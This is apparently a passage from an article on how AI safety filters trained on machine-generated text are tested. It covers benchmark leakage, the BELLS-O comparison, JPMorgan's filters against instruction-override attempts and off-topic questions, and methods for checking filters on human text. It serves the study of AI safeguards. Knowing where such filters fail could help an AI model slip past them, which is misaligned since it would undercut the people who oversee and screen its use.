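Most of these scores come from developers testing their own products. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that Qwen3Guard 8B classified 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks correctly but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the model's training data, and the test does not show whether training on generated data caused the gap.

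*BELLS-O* (2026), by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, who sell no filters, compared 33 filters from 17 developers. Its test of user messages used 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless texts. An uncensored model based on Mistral generated 380 of the harmful texts. In the first run, a small Mistral model performed best by a wide margin, detecting about 97% of the harmful texts. The researchers suspected that it recognised the writing of a related model.

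They trained a model from outside the test to turn Mistral-style paraphrases back into the human originals, then had it paraphrase the 380 texts. The Mistral filter's detection rate fell to 94%, and no other filter's score moved much. Since only 380 of the 1,100 harmful texts had changed, the Mistral filter's detection rate on those must have fallen by roughly 9 points, which fits their explanation. After the paraphrasing, they also compared scores on the generated texts with scores on the rest and found no extra advantage for Mistral's models, but they had no independent test for traces of the generator.

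Even after the paraphrasing, 20 of 24 filters detected the generated texts at a higher rate than the others, by a median of 2.8 points. The gap is small partly because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases and detection rates were already high. Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode had the highest detection rate, 94.9%, with no false alarms on the harmless texts.

The benchmark's test of chatbot replies consists entirely of generated text. The researchers left hate speech out of this test because hateful prompts are mostly statements, and a model's reply tends to agree without adding anything harmful. Anthropic trains its own filters on text generated from a written set of principles, but the comparison doesn't include them because outsiders can't use them separately from the company's models.

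### New rules and new formats

The cleanest test on human text comes from JPMorgan Chase, though it doesn't involve hate speech. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes filters that enforce rules specific to two internal chatbots. One filter blocks attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, and the other blocks off-topic questions. For each filter, the researchers took several hundred harmless questions from real users and had a language model generate an equal number of violations. They tested the filters only on real questions that people had labelled.

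A filter trained this way could learn to recognise machine writing instead of violations, as could one trained on the Hindi and Vietnamese data, where only the hateful class gained machine-written text. To reduce the risk, Lakara and colleagues used a second model to predict which texts were generated and to generate explanations for its predictions, which they used to revise the generator's prompt. The table shows macro-F1 on the real questions.

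| Filter | Overriding instructions | Off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no training | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt only | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 1B, violations from a single prompt | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 1B, violations from the revised prompts | 0.92 | 0.66 |

The filter for overridden instructions worked well, and it beat GPT-5.2 even when trained on violations generated with a single prompt. The off-topic filter beat GPT-5.2 only with the revised prompts, and its accuracy was still 76%, while letting every question through would score 77%. Its macro-F1 was higher because it caught some off-topic questions, but it wrongly blocked a similar number of legitimate ones. The test had only 46 off-topic questions, so these scores are imprecise.

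Generated text can also supply formats that people rarely label. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) had a model turn 1,000 cases from public safety datasets into long conversations and records of AI agents at work, then used these to fine-tune the smallest Qwen3Guard model. Its F1 rose by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, and hardly changed on ordinary prompts and replies. They also changed the training method, so the data may not explain the whole gain.

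### Checking a filter on human text

A developer who generates examples of a rare category still has to find real ones to test the filter on. At OpenAI's 2022 base rate, it would take about 59,000 random texts to find 100 hateful ones. Using the classifier to select texts, as Markov and colleagues did, would cut that to about 3,200. But a set selected this way over-represents texts the classifier scores as likely to be hateful, which makes recall look too high. So some of the test texts should come from a random sample, and the developer should weight the results to match real traffic.

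Testing a filter for a new policy requires real messages that people have labelled under that policy, because the labels in existing benchmarks follow other rules. If the training data paired harmless text written by people with violations generated by a model, the developer should separately test the two missing combinations, which are violations written by people and harmless text generated by models. A filter that misses the human violations and flags the harmless generated text has learned to detect machine writing. Lakara and colleagues tested only violations written by people, which matter more for a filter on user messages.

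The most relevant text for testing a filter on chatbot replies comes from the chatbot it will screen, and the developer needs a new sample whenever the model changes. The same filter often screens users' messages, and a cut-off that suits polished replies may not suit short, misspelled messages. ToxicChat prompts are a reasonable first check for user messages, but they come from people trying out chatbot demos. A company with its own users can label a sample of their messages and set a separate cut-off for them.
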